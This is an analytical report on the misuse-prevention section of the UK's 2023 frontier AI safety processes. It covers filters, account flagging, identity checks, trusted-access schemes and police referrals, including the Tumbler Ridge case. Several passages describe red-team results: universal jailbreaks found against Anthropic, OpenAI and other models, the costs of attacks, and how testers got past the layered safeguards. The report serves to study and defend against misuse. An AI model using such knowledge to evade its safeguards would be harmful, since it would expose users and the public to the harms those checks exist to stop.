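# Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse in the UK's 2023 "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety"

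## What the UK document is and what it asks on misuse

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is a list of safety measures for companies that build the most capable AI models. The government published it on 27 October 2023, five days before opening an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The law firm Wiggin, in *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. One of the document's nine sections covers misuse, the deliberate use of a released model for harmful or illegal ends, such as writing phishing emails or producing fake intimate images of a former partner.

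### Who wrote it and what status it has

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies ahead of the summit. The companies' answers and the government's list of safety processes came out on the same day, according to the UK Government's accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intended the list partly as a companion to those answers, so that readers could see what each company's policy covered and what it left out. Four Oxford academics and nine organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, contributed comments or suggestions. The companies also saw the text before publication.

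The government stressed that none of the document's measures, including those on misuse, were binding. It called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, not "government policy that must be enacted", and mandated no particular combination of measures. Some were already in use at AI companies, while others were only proposals from academics and civil society. The government acknowledged that a few might be technically infeasible or undesirable.

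The document is a little more prescriptive than a list of options. The government also offered it as a guide to "what good policy might look like", and wrote many of the practices as commands ("Apply content filters to both model inputs and model outputs"). A reader who saw only that page could easily mistake the document for a set of requirements. The government expected to update the list regularly, but its web page for the document, which files it as a "policy paper" of the Sunak administration, shows no change since the day of publication.

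### Where the misuse section came from

The nine processes are responsible capability scaling (setting risk thresholds in advance, with safeguards for each), model evaluations and red teaming (tests, some by people acting as attackers), reporting and information sharing, security controls, a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, identifiers of AI-generated material, research on AI risks, preventing and monitoring misuse, and controls on training data.

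Six of the nine processes come from voluntary commitments that many leading companies made in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The American text has eight commitments. Two of them, on sharing information about risks and on publishing reports about each major model, correspond to a single British process, and a pledge to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change has no British counterpart. A seventh process, responsible capability scaling, was a newer idea that several companies had begun to put into practice. The British government added the last two, on misuse and training data, because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than companies had already promised.

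In the American commitments, the companies had agreed to test their models for misuse, research ways to make models more robust against it, work towards sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards, and report which uses of a model were appropriate and which were not. Almost all of this concerns the model and what the company knows about it. None of the eight commitments covers monitoring what customers do with a model after release or cutting off those who do harm with it, which is mostly what the British section is about.

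### The six practices

In order, the government invites companies to do the following.

1. Find patterns of misuse and respond to them. Companies study how people misuse their own models and those of other developers, report broad figures such as the number of users they have banned, and decide how long to keep usage logs, the stored record of users' requests and the model's answers.
2. Filter what goes into the model and what comes out. A content filter blocks a harmful request before the model processes it, or a harmful answer before the user sees it, and the government wants filters that withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards.
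3. Take further measures against harmful outputs. These include fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples or feedback), a standing instruction to ignore harmful requests, and "rejection sampling", in which the system generates several answers, scores each for harm and shows the user only the least harmful.
4. Limit the access of suspicious users to the API, the interface through which customers query a model that stays on the provider's computers. The measures run from warnings to bans, with a route of appeal, stricter identity checks where the risk is higher, and some capabilities for trusted users only.
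5. Prepare for worst cases. A company builds the means to return everyone quickly to an earlier version of a model, or to withdraw the model altogether, and settles beforehand who can approve such a step.
6. Keep reviewing what the safeguards achieve and what they cost. The costs include legitimate requests that a filter blocks by mistake, loss of privacy, and limits on users' freedom to discuss sensitive subjects.

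The interventions become broader down the list. A filter blocks one request, a ban removes one customer, and withdrawing the model cuts off everyone, including customers who have built it into their own products and done nothing wrong. It therefore makes sense that the government ends with the drawbacks of intervening. It suggests concrete ways to measure these drawbacks, such as sampling blocked requests and counting how many were harmless.

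### Why the section covers only models behind an API

Nearly everything on that list depends on where the model runs. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. A provider that offers access through an API keeps the weights. Customers send requests over the internet and the provider's machines compute the answers, so the provider can filter both, log them and tie them to an account. A developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places both approaches on a wider range, from systems that a company keeps for internal use to releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. The UK Government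 uses "open-source" loosely, for any public release of weights.

The document's misuse section covers only API models, because their provider can see how people use the model, has more control over that use and over the safeguards, and can update the model or roll it back after release. Later work has mostly added detail to these reasons. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven things that a hosting developer can do, from setting rate limits to shutting the model down, and notes that the developer can do none of them to a downloaded copy. Whoever has that copy can remove the safety mechanisms, connect the model to other tools and pass it on without the developer knowing.

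Many of the safeguards on the UK list weaken or fail once a model's weights are released. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this took the removal of a few lines of code. Fine-tuning against harmful answers works better because it changes the weights themselves. But users can fine-tune too, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that they have produced thousands of open-weight text models with the specific aim of disabling safeguards. Bans, identity checks and withdrawal don't work because users need no account with the developer.

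The advice to study how people misuse models, including other developers' models, carries over best to open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that open-weight developers infer likely misuse from abuse of comparable API models, watch the modified versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with each other. Developers can also embed a "fingerprint" in the weights so that altered copies can be traced to their source. The framework acknowledges that these indirect signals still leave gaps in what a developer can see.

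The UK document says that open-weight developers can still reduce misuse to some extent, for example by "endeavouring to enforce" their licences, which set the terms on which others may use the weights. Enforcement would probably be difficult, because a developer would first have to discover that a stranger had broken the terms on a private machine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that licence terms often face significant enforcement problems. For models above a set level of risk that still have clear scientific value, the paper proposes offering the download only to researchers whose credentials have been checked, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. This restores an identity check, but only at the moment of download.

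The stronger British advice on open weights is in the section on capability scaling. The government classes open release as irreversible, recommends small or reversible releases first, and asks companies to weigh the considerable benefits of open models to researchers against the fact that a released model cannot be recalled. It did not say which consideration should outweigh the other, and the summit did not settle the question. A week later, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that open source remained one of the big unanswered questions. He described advocates who want powerful systems to be transparent, adaptable and not controlled solely by a few American companies, and opponents who regard publication as "irreversible proliferation".

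Leaving out open-weight models was reasonable for a text about monitoring, since their developers can monitor so little of how they are used. But the omission matters more now. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes, the capability gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably, so a growing share of what a frontier model can do is available in models to which most of the six practices cannot be applied.

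### What counts as misuse, and who writes the rules

Even for API models, the section does not settle what counts as misuse. The UK Government concedes that "the distinction between misuse and legitimate use can be ambiguous" and leaves companies to consider which uses they should prevent. Its own examples show how hard this can be. A safety researcher who probes a model for weaknesses sends much the same inputs as an attacker, and a person in distress who asks about self-harm may trigger a filter meant to protect people like them.

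Misuse is hard to identify partly because it depends on intention, and a provider sees only text. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They call it an "undeniably contentious and political concept" because people disagree about what is harmful, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. (Their paper seems closely related to the UK document. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organisations the government thanks, and a sentence on watermarking is almost identical in the two documents.) A company with a public API can't choose its cases this way, because it has to decide about every request. Each time it tightens a restriction, it risks what the paper calls an unfavourable "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which the restriction prevents more good use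 than bad.

The government's phrase "harmful and/or illegal" does little to define misuse, because a use can be harmful without being illegal. Disinformation is one of its leading examples of misuse, and much of it is legal.

Companies usually settle such questions with an acceptable use policy, their published rules on what users may not do with a model. None of the six practices includes publishing one. Yet a filter has to block something specific, and a ban is hard to justify or appeal without a written rule that the user could have read. When Anderljung and Hazell asked DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, it returned a notice that the request might not follow "our content policy". The filter was crude, but its notice referred to a written policy. The UK section does ask companies to explain their policies on reducing access,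 so that users can appeal. But those policies cover what happens to a user under suspicion, and a company could publish them without saying which uses it forbids.

The government comes closest to asking for such rules in the section on reporting and information sharing. It suggests that companies releasing a model could publish "domains of inappropriate and appropriate use", or guidelines for telling one from the other, in wording close to that of the American commitments. It also suggests telling downstream users which uses are against the terms of service. But it assumes those terms exist, and does not discuss what they ought to forbid or connect them to the filters and bans in the misuse section. A company deciding what to forbid would have only scattered examples to go on (cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse and advice on building weapons), so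 two companies could adopt all six practices in full and still enforce quite different rules.

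## Setting rules of use and detecting when they are broken

Companies' rules vary widely. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct prohibitions across the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and that of Writer, a smaller company, 14. The most common were on disinformation and harassment, each in 26 of the 30 policies, followed by discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to children, each in 21. Only seven policies named weapons. The gap in coverage is smaller than it looks, because Klyman counted a prohibition only where the wording was nearly identical, and a general ban on illegal activity would presumably cover much of the same ground.

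An acceptable use policy is part of a contract, either the terms of service or the model's licence, and it entitles the developer to limit or close the account of anyone who breaks it. The policy is hard to apply to a particular request because the developer can't see the user's intention. For example, a user might ask for an email that appears to come from a bank and tells customers to confirm their passwords. A thief who asked for this would breach most policies, but a company trainer teaching staff to spot such emails probably wouldn't. Developers therefore also need rules about what the model may write, whoever is asking. Klyman calls these model behaviour policies and notes that they are generally broader than the rules for users.

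In 2024 Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies out of 100 on what they make public, now gives points for disclosing how a company enforces its policy and how often. Several companies explained their enforcement for the 2024 edition. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score then fell from 58 to about 40, with the use of models after release among the most opaque topics. New criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, but a few companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

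### From the request to the answer

The input filter checks the request for the bank email first. This filter is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more misuse but also more legitimate requests. The UK Government also suggests "content modifiers", which rewrite a harmful request so that it produces a harmless answer. It asks companies to guard the filters too, because someone who obtained a classifier that scores aggression, for instance, could use it to train a more aggressive model.

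If the request passes, the model's fine-tuning largely determines whether it answers or refuses. In the best-known method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. In a variant, an AI model rates the answers using a list of principles written by people. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and that it is hard to specify the desired behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably in all its real uses.

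A provider can give a model a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune it to behave as though the instruction were always there. The instruction takes less work, because the provider can change it without retraining the model. Neither method removes the model's knowledge of how to write a fraudulent email, so a user who finds the right wording may still get one. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures, that attackers given ten tries to get round a model's safeguards succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard that stops 93% of attempts can still be a poor defence against a persistent attacker.

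Rejection sampling generates several draft answers and shows the user only the one that a scorer rates least harmful. Suppose that each draft is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the scorer never makes a mistake. The user then sees a harmful answer only if all *n* drafts are harmful, which has probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 4, that is one answer in 10,000, compared with one in ten for a single draft.

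Real drafts aren't independent, because the same model writes them all from the same prompt. In an extreme case, one prompt in ten leads the model to write only harmful drafts and the other nine lead to none. The average *p* is still 0.1, but harm gets through one time in ten however many drafts the system writes. A successful jailbreak has roughly this effect. The scorer also makes mistakes. If it ranks a harmful draft above a safe one in 1% of requests, the failure rate can't fall below 1%, which is a hundred times the ideal figure. Four drafts also take about four times as much computing as one.

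The output filter comes last and can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. It works better if it checks the request too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, compared separate input and output filters with a single filter that evaluates the answer in the context of the request. The single filter more than halved the rate at which testers found serious failures, but cost 50% more to run.

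Developers combine these measures in the hope that one will stop what another misses, which again depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers of similar design tended to misclassify the same conversations, so combining them helped only modestly. Combining a classifier with a probe, a detector that reads the protected model's internal activity and needs very little compute, helped much more because their mistakes overlapped less.

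### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good filter's results are hard to act on when harmful requests are rare, because most of the requests it flags can be harmless. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 requests and wrongly flag about 50,000, so only about 0.2% of flags would be right. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, 98% of flags would still be wrong.

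Counting flags per account works much better. Suppose the requests come from 500,000 users who each send 20 a day, and five of those users send all the harmful ones. The filter will flag each of the five about 19 times. An innocent user has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being flagged three or more times. Reviewing every account with at least three flags therefore means checking the five harmful users and about 67 innocent ones, which people can do by hand.

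This calculation treats false positives as random, but a virologist or a security researcher may trigger the same filter every day. If 1% of users accounted for half of the false positives, the rule would flag about 4,500 innocent people, most of them specialists with good reasons for asking. The rule also depends on misuse being concentrated in a few accounts. If the 100 harmful requests each came from a different account, the rule would find none of them on most days.

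### Logs, reviewers and privacy

A provider must keep some record of flags to count them per account, and keeping that record longer lets it detect slower patterns. The UK Government notes that after a severe case of misuse a company may need logs from several months earlier to work out what happened, but that long retention can intrude disproportionately on privacy. It doesn't specify how many days to keep them. One compromise would be to keep the date and score of each flag for a long time but delete the text early. The provider could still count flags, but an investigator could no longer read what the user had asked.

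The government recommends a mix of automated and human review of flags, because automated review misses intricate cases while human review is slow and intrusive. If people reviewed every flag at the invented provider, at one minute each, they would spend over 800 hours a day reading, nearly all of it on harmless requests. Reviewing only the 72 accounts with three or more flags would mean reading 1,440 requests. This is far less intrusive overall, but more intrusive for the 67 innocent users among them, because a reviewer reads everything they wrote that day.

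To reduce such drawbacks, the government suggests "structured transparency", or methods that let someone learn particular facts from data without seeing all of it. Anthropic has piloted a version of this for research, giving three outside groups aggregate data on how people use its model Claude through what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis tool. Aggregate data can show that a type of misuse is growing, but not whether the person who asked for the bank email was a thief.

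Users can weigh the loss of privacy only if they know what data a company keeps and for how long. A company earns a point on the transparency index for publishing a policy on retaining and deleting data. In 2025, Wan and colleagues judged that OpenAI had disclosed enough to earn the point but Anthropic had not.

### What companies report about misuse

Logs also supply the data for public reports. The UK Government gives two examples of figures to report, the rate of harmful inputs filtered and the number of users banned, and both are easy to misread. The invented provider could truthfully announce that its filter had blocked 50,000 requests in a day when only 100 were harmful. The number of bans depends on how hard a company looks for misuse as well as on how much there is, so a company that looks carefully may appear to have more misuse than others.

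In practice, companies publish little that would allow a comparison. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a 2026 review of 13 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups. The review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Providers do report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, probably in part because American law requires online services to report it when they find it. How common other kinds of misuse are remains unknown. Some companies also voluntarily disclose security incidents, but these disclosures often leave out wider harms to users and society. Smith notes that the public knows more than ever about how people use the models and how the models may affect jobs, but not how often they cause harm.

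Before anyone could estimate how common misuse is, a company would have to publish how many requests it examined, what share of flags its reviewers confirmed, and how many harmful requests its filter missed. Sampling the blocked requests, as the government recommends, shows what share of flags are correct. Misses are much harder to count. The government suggests random audits of usage logs, but the hypothetical filter lets through only five harmful requests among nearly ten million, so someone who read 10,000 allowed requests a day would find one about every 200 days.

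### Testing safeguards by attacking them

Companies therefore rely heavily on paying or inviting people to attack their safeguards. The results mean little unless the company has said beforehand what the safeguards are supposed to stop. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a method in five steps. The developer

1. states what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind;
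2. lists the safeguards it will use;
3. gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it;
4. plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks keep appearing;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why.

The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, followed this in May 2025 with an example safety case, the kind of written argument that the fifth step calls for.

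Anthropic has published detailed trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first trial in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a prototype. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people tried to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

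Anthropic then tested a lighter version with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public trial of a protected model that February, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

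Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the company had made a universal jailbreak the target, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. This seems right, because someone who wants one dangerous answer only needs a jailbreak that works once.

The trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe partly answers this objection, because they also counted attacks that worked on more than five of eight questions. Their newest system checks all traffic with the low-compute probe and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that passed the five-question threshold and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the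 system adds about 1% to the compute needed and reduces refusals by 87%.

The improvement in cost is clear, but the other gains are less certain. The 87% drop in refusals is measured against the previous year's figure of 0.38%. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, where the older design's failure rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be partly luck. No one found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version during the paid contest, but experts working outside the contest later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

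Government testers have had similar success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and the institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

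A July 2026 comparison by the research non-profit FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also found wide differences between companies. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a subject. The cost was $58 across all the subjects tested for xAI's Grok 4.5, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

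Other people had nevertheless broken both of the stronger models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reports that the restrictions meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks lasted only days. According to the news site Forkast, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that allowed it to carry out long tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI's cover only a limited set of attacks by someone using its toolkit. FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would probably do better, and that passing its tests does not certify a model as secure.

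A jailbreak found in a test may still be hard for a real attacker to find, because the attempts leave traces that can get an account banned. From May 2025 the UK institute spent several months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to fixes in the product, policy enforcement and classifiers. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. The institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

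OpenAI reported that by the end of testing, evading every layer took sophisticated techniques, and that the testers set off many flags while developing such an attack. A real attacker would therefore probably have lost their account before finishing. This protection depends on the company acting on the flags and on the attacker not being able to simply open another account.

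## Restricting users' access and responding to serious misuse

A flag is a reason to review an account but is rarely sufficient reason to close it, since even the repeatedly flagged users in the invented example above were mostly innocent.

### From a warning to a ban

The UK Government suggests warnings, further investigation, rate limits, stricter filters and bans as responses to an account that behaves suspiciously, for example one that has several requests blocked by a filter in quick succession.

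A warning has little effect on an innocent user, but an attacker who receives one learns that the provider has noticed. An investigation intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send, mainly hampers people who search for jailbreaks by automated trial and error. At 100 requests a day, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes 100 days, but the limit doesn't stop someone who needs only one answer. A stricter filter applied only to a suspect's account will block more of their harmless requests as well as more of the harmful ones.

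OpenAI uses much of this range. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced milder steps for conversations about violence. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs, and will be able to end a chat in which the user seems fixated on hurting someone. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. These steps suit an uncertain case better than a ban, because a wrongly suspected person loses much less. However, the announcement didn't define the warning signs.

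The UK Government wants users to understand why a company might reduce their access, and to be able to appeal or offer evidence that their behaviour was legitimate. But a precise explanation of what triggered a ban also helps future attackers avoid the trigger. A company can reduce this risk by telling the user which rule they broke while keeping the detection method secret. OpenAI lets users appeal against its enforcement decisions.

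The government also asks companies to avoid restricting safety researchers and people seeking help with subjects like self-harm. Researchers know their work will set off filters, so a company can approve their accounts beforehand. It can't expect a person in distress to apply for permission, so it has to get its first response right. OpenAI's policy is to show local crisis services, encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases direct them to emergency help. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but the parent can't read the conversation.

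### Identity checks and trusted access

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account with a new email address. Know Your Customer (KYC) checks make this harder by tying each account to a real person or organisation. The UK Government proposes tiered checks, with stricter ones, such as proof of identity, for very heavy use and for models that are more dangerous or have fewer safeguards. It also suggests trusted access, in which only verified users at established businesses, non-profits and universities can use the riskiest models, have looser filters or fine-tune models.

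OpenAI has applied an identity check to its API more generally. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a rule requiring organisations to verify their identity before using the newest models, probably with a developer's government photo ID.

The most detailed schemes are for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. A defender who wants to know whether a software flaw is serious may have to write code that exploits it, so a filter that blocks such code will block defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, relax the safeguards for approved users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the company's separate scheme for biology. The table gives the main terms as of late 2026.

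| Scheme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or business verification; a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Staff background checks and other security controls; evidence of expertise, such as a testing accreditation |
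| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems; what the tier below doesn't allow them to do |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models | For individuals, verified identity, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more capable models; access to specialised cyber models | Information about the organisation, its security skills and its planned work |
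| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Approved biology work with its general models | Verified identity and affiliation; a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

Checks become stricter as the capabilities become more dangerous, much as the UK document proposed. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the highest tier. Both companies admit individuals to their lowest cyber tier, whereas the document mentions only people at established organisations. This helps independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, though the higher tiers are generally closed to them.

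Every tier keeps some restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all levels. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Daybreak Blue users, so they may get more help from a weaker model than from Astra.

In biology, OpenAI relies heavily on customers to police their own staff. Applicants vouch that they have controls such as a named person who watches for insider threats, and they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations with adequate security, controls against misuse and research of clear public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offered it to American enterprise customers in April 2026, then to eligible organisations worldwide that September.

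Verification makes a ban harder to evade, but it also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. This is presumably one reason OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key. A person who passes every check may still misuse the model. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

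The burden falls mostly on legitimate users, since they are the ones who apply honestly. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, so a researcher may give up anonymity and some confidentiality. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

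Refused applicants may also struggle to find out why they were refused. OpenAI states that its support staff can't override a failed identity verification or give details of the checks behind it. This falls short of the UK Government's advice on reasons and appeals, if that advice applies to refusals of extra access as well as to bans. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

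### When to tell the authorities

Closing an account protects the provider's service but may not protect the person the user intends to harm. The UK Government suggests that companies write protocols for telling the authorities about a user. These would cover answering government requests for data and volunteering information, for instance when a company has reason to think someone is attempting to cause grave harm. The document doesn't specify how likely or imminent the harm should be before a company reports it.

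Government requests to OpenAI for users' data are increasing. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data for 62. It also received 224 requests for other data and disclosed some for 146. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. In the following six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, it received 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

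Volunteering information is harder because the company has to judge the danger itself. For child sexual abuse material, American law largely determines what must be reported, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. For threats of violence, OpenAI sets its own threshold. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The figures show how much rarer referrals are where a company must judge what someone will do next, but they can't be compared as measures of diligence because one kind of behaviour may be far more common than the other.

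### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and then killed herself.

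O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company hadn't alerted the authorities because its reviewers hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert them.

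According to the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI defended its high threshold by arguing that excessive enforcement can cause distress, for example when police turn up at a user's home. Mistakes in reporting users to the police also have very different consequences from mistakes in banning them. Suppose that 10,000 users write about violence seriously enough to lose their accounts, and ten of them would go on to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would send the police to 9,990 people who were not going to attack anyone, but failing to report one of the ten could lead to someone's death.

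The requirement for imminent planning was nevertheless a poor fit for a chatbot company, because a user may reveal an intention to kill without telling ChatGPT the target, the weapon or the date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible for this reason, that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. It had begun work on the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. The new criteria can help with old cases only if someone reviews those cases again. Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

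The ban also failed: OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, periodic checks of the thresholds for automatic flags, and a direct contact for the Canadian police. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

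It remains uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But the ban came about eight months before the attack, and the effect of a call would have depended on what the police and others did with the information. OpenAI has asked for the lawsuits over the shooting to be moved to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about causes is there (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The province can't easily assess the original decision because OpenAI has refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

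*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for more openness from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals shows why openness matters, because the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown of outcomes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the more flexible criteria find more people who are dangerous or mostly send officers to harmless ones. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

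### Rolling back or withdrawing a model

Sanctions on individuals may not be enough if thousands of people learn the same harmful technique, or if one use could be catastrophic. The UK Government suggests that companies prepare to return all users to an earlier version of the model, or withdraw the model, in cases of "egregious, widespread or consistent harms". An assessment of companies' 2023 policies found that none met this practice.

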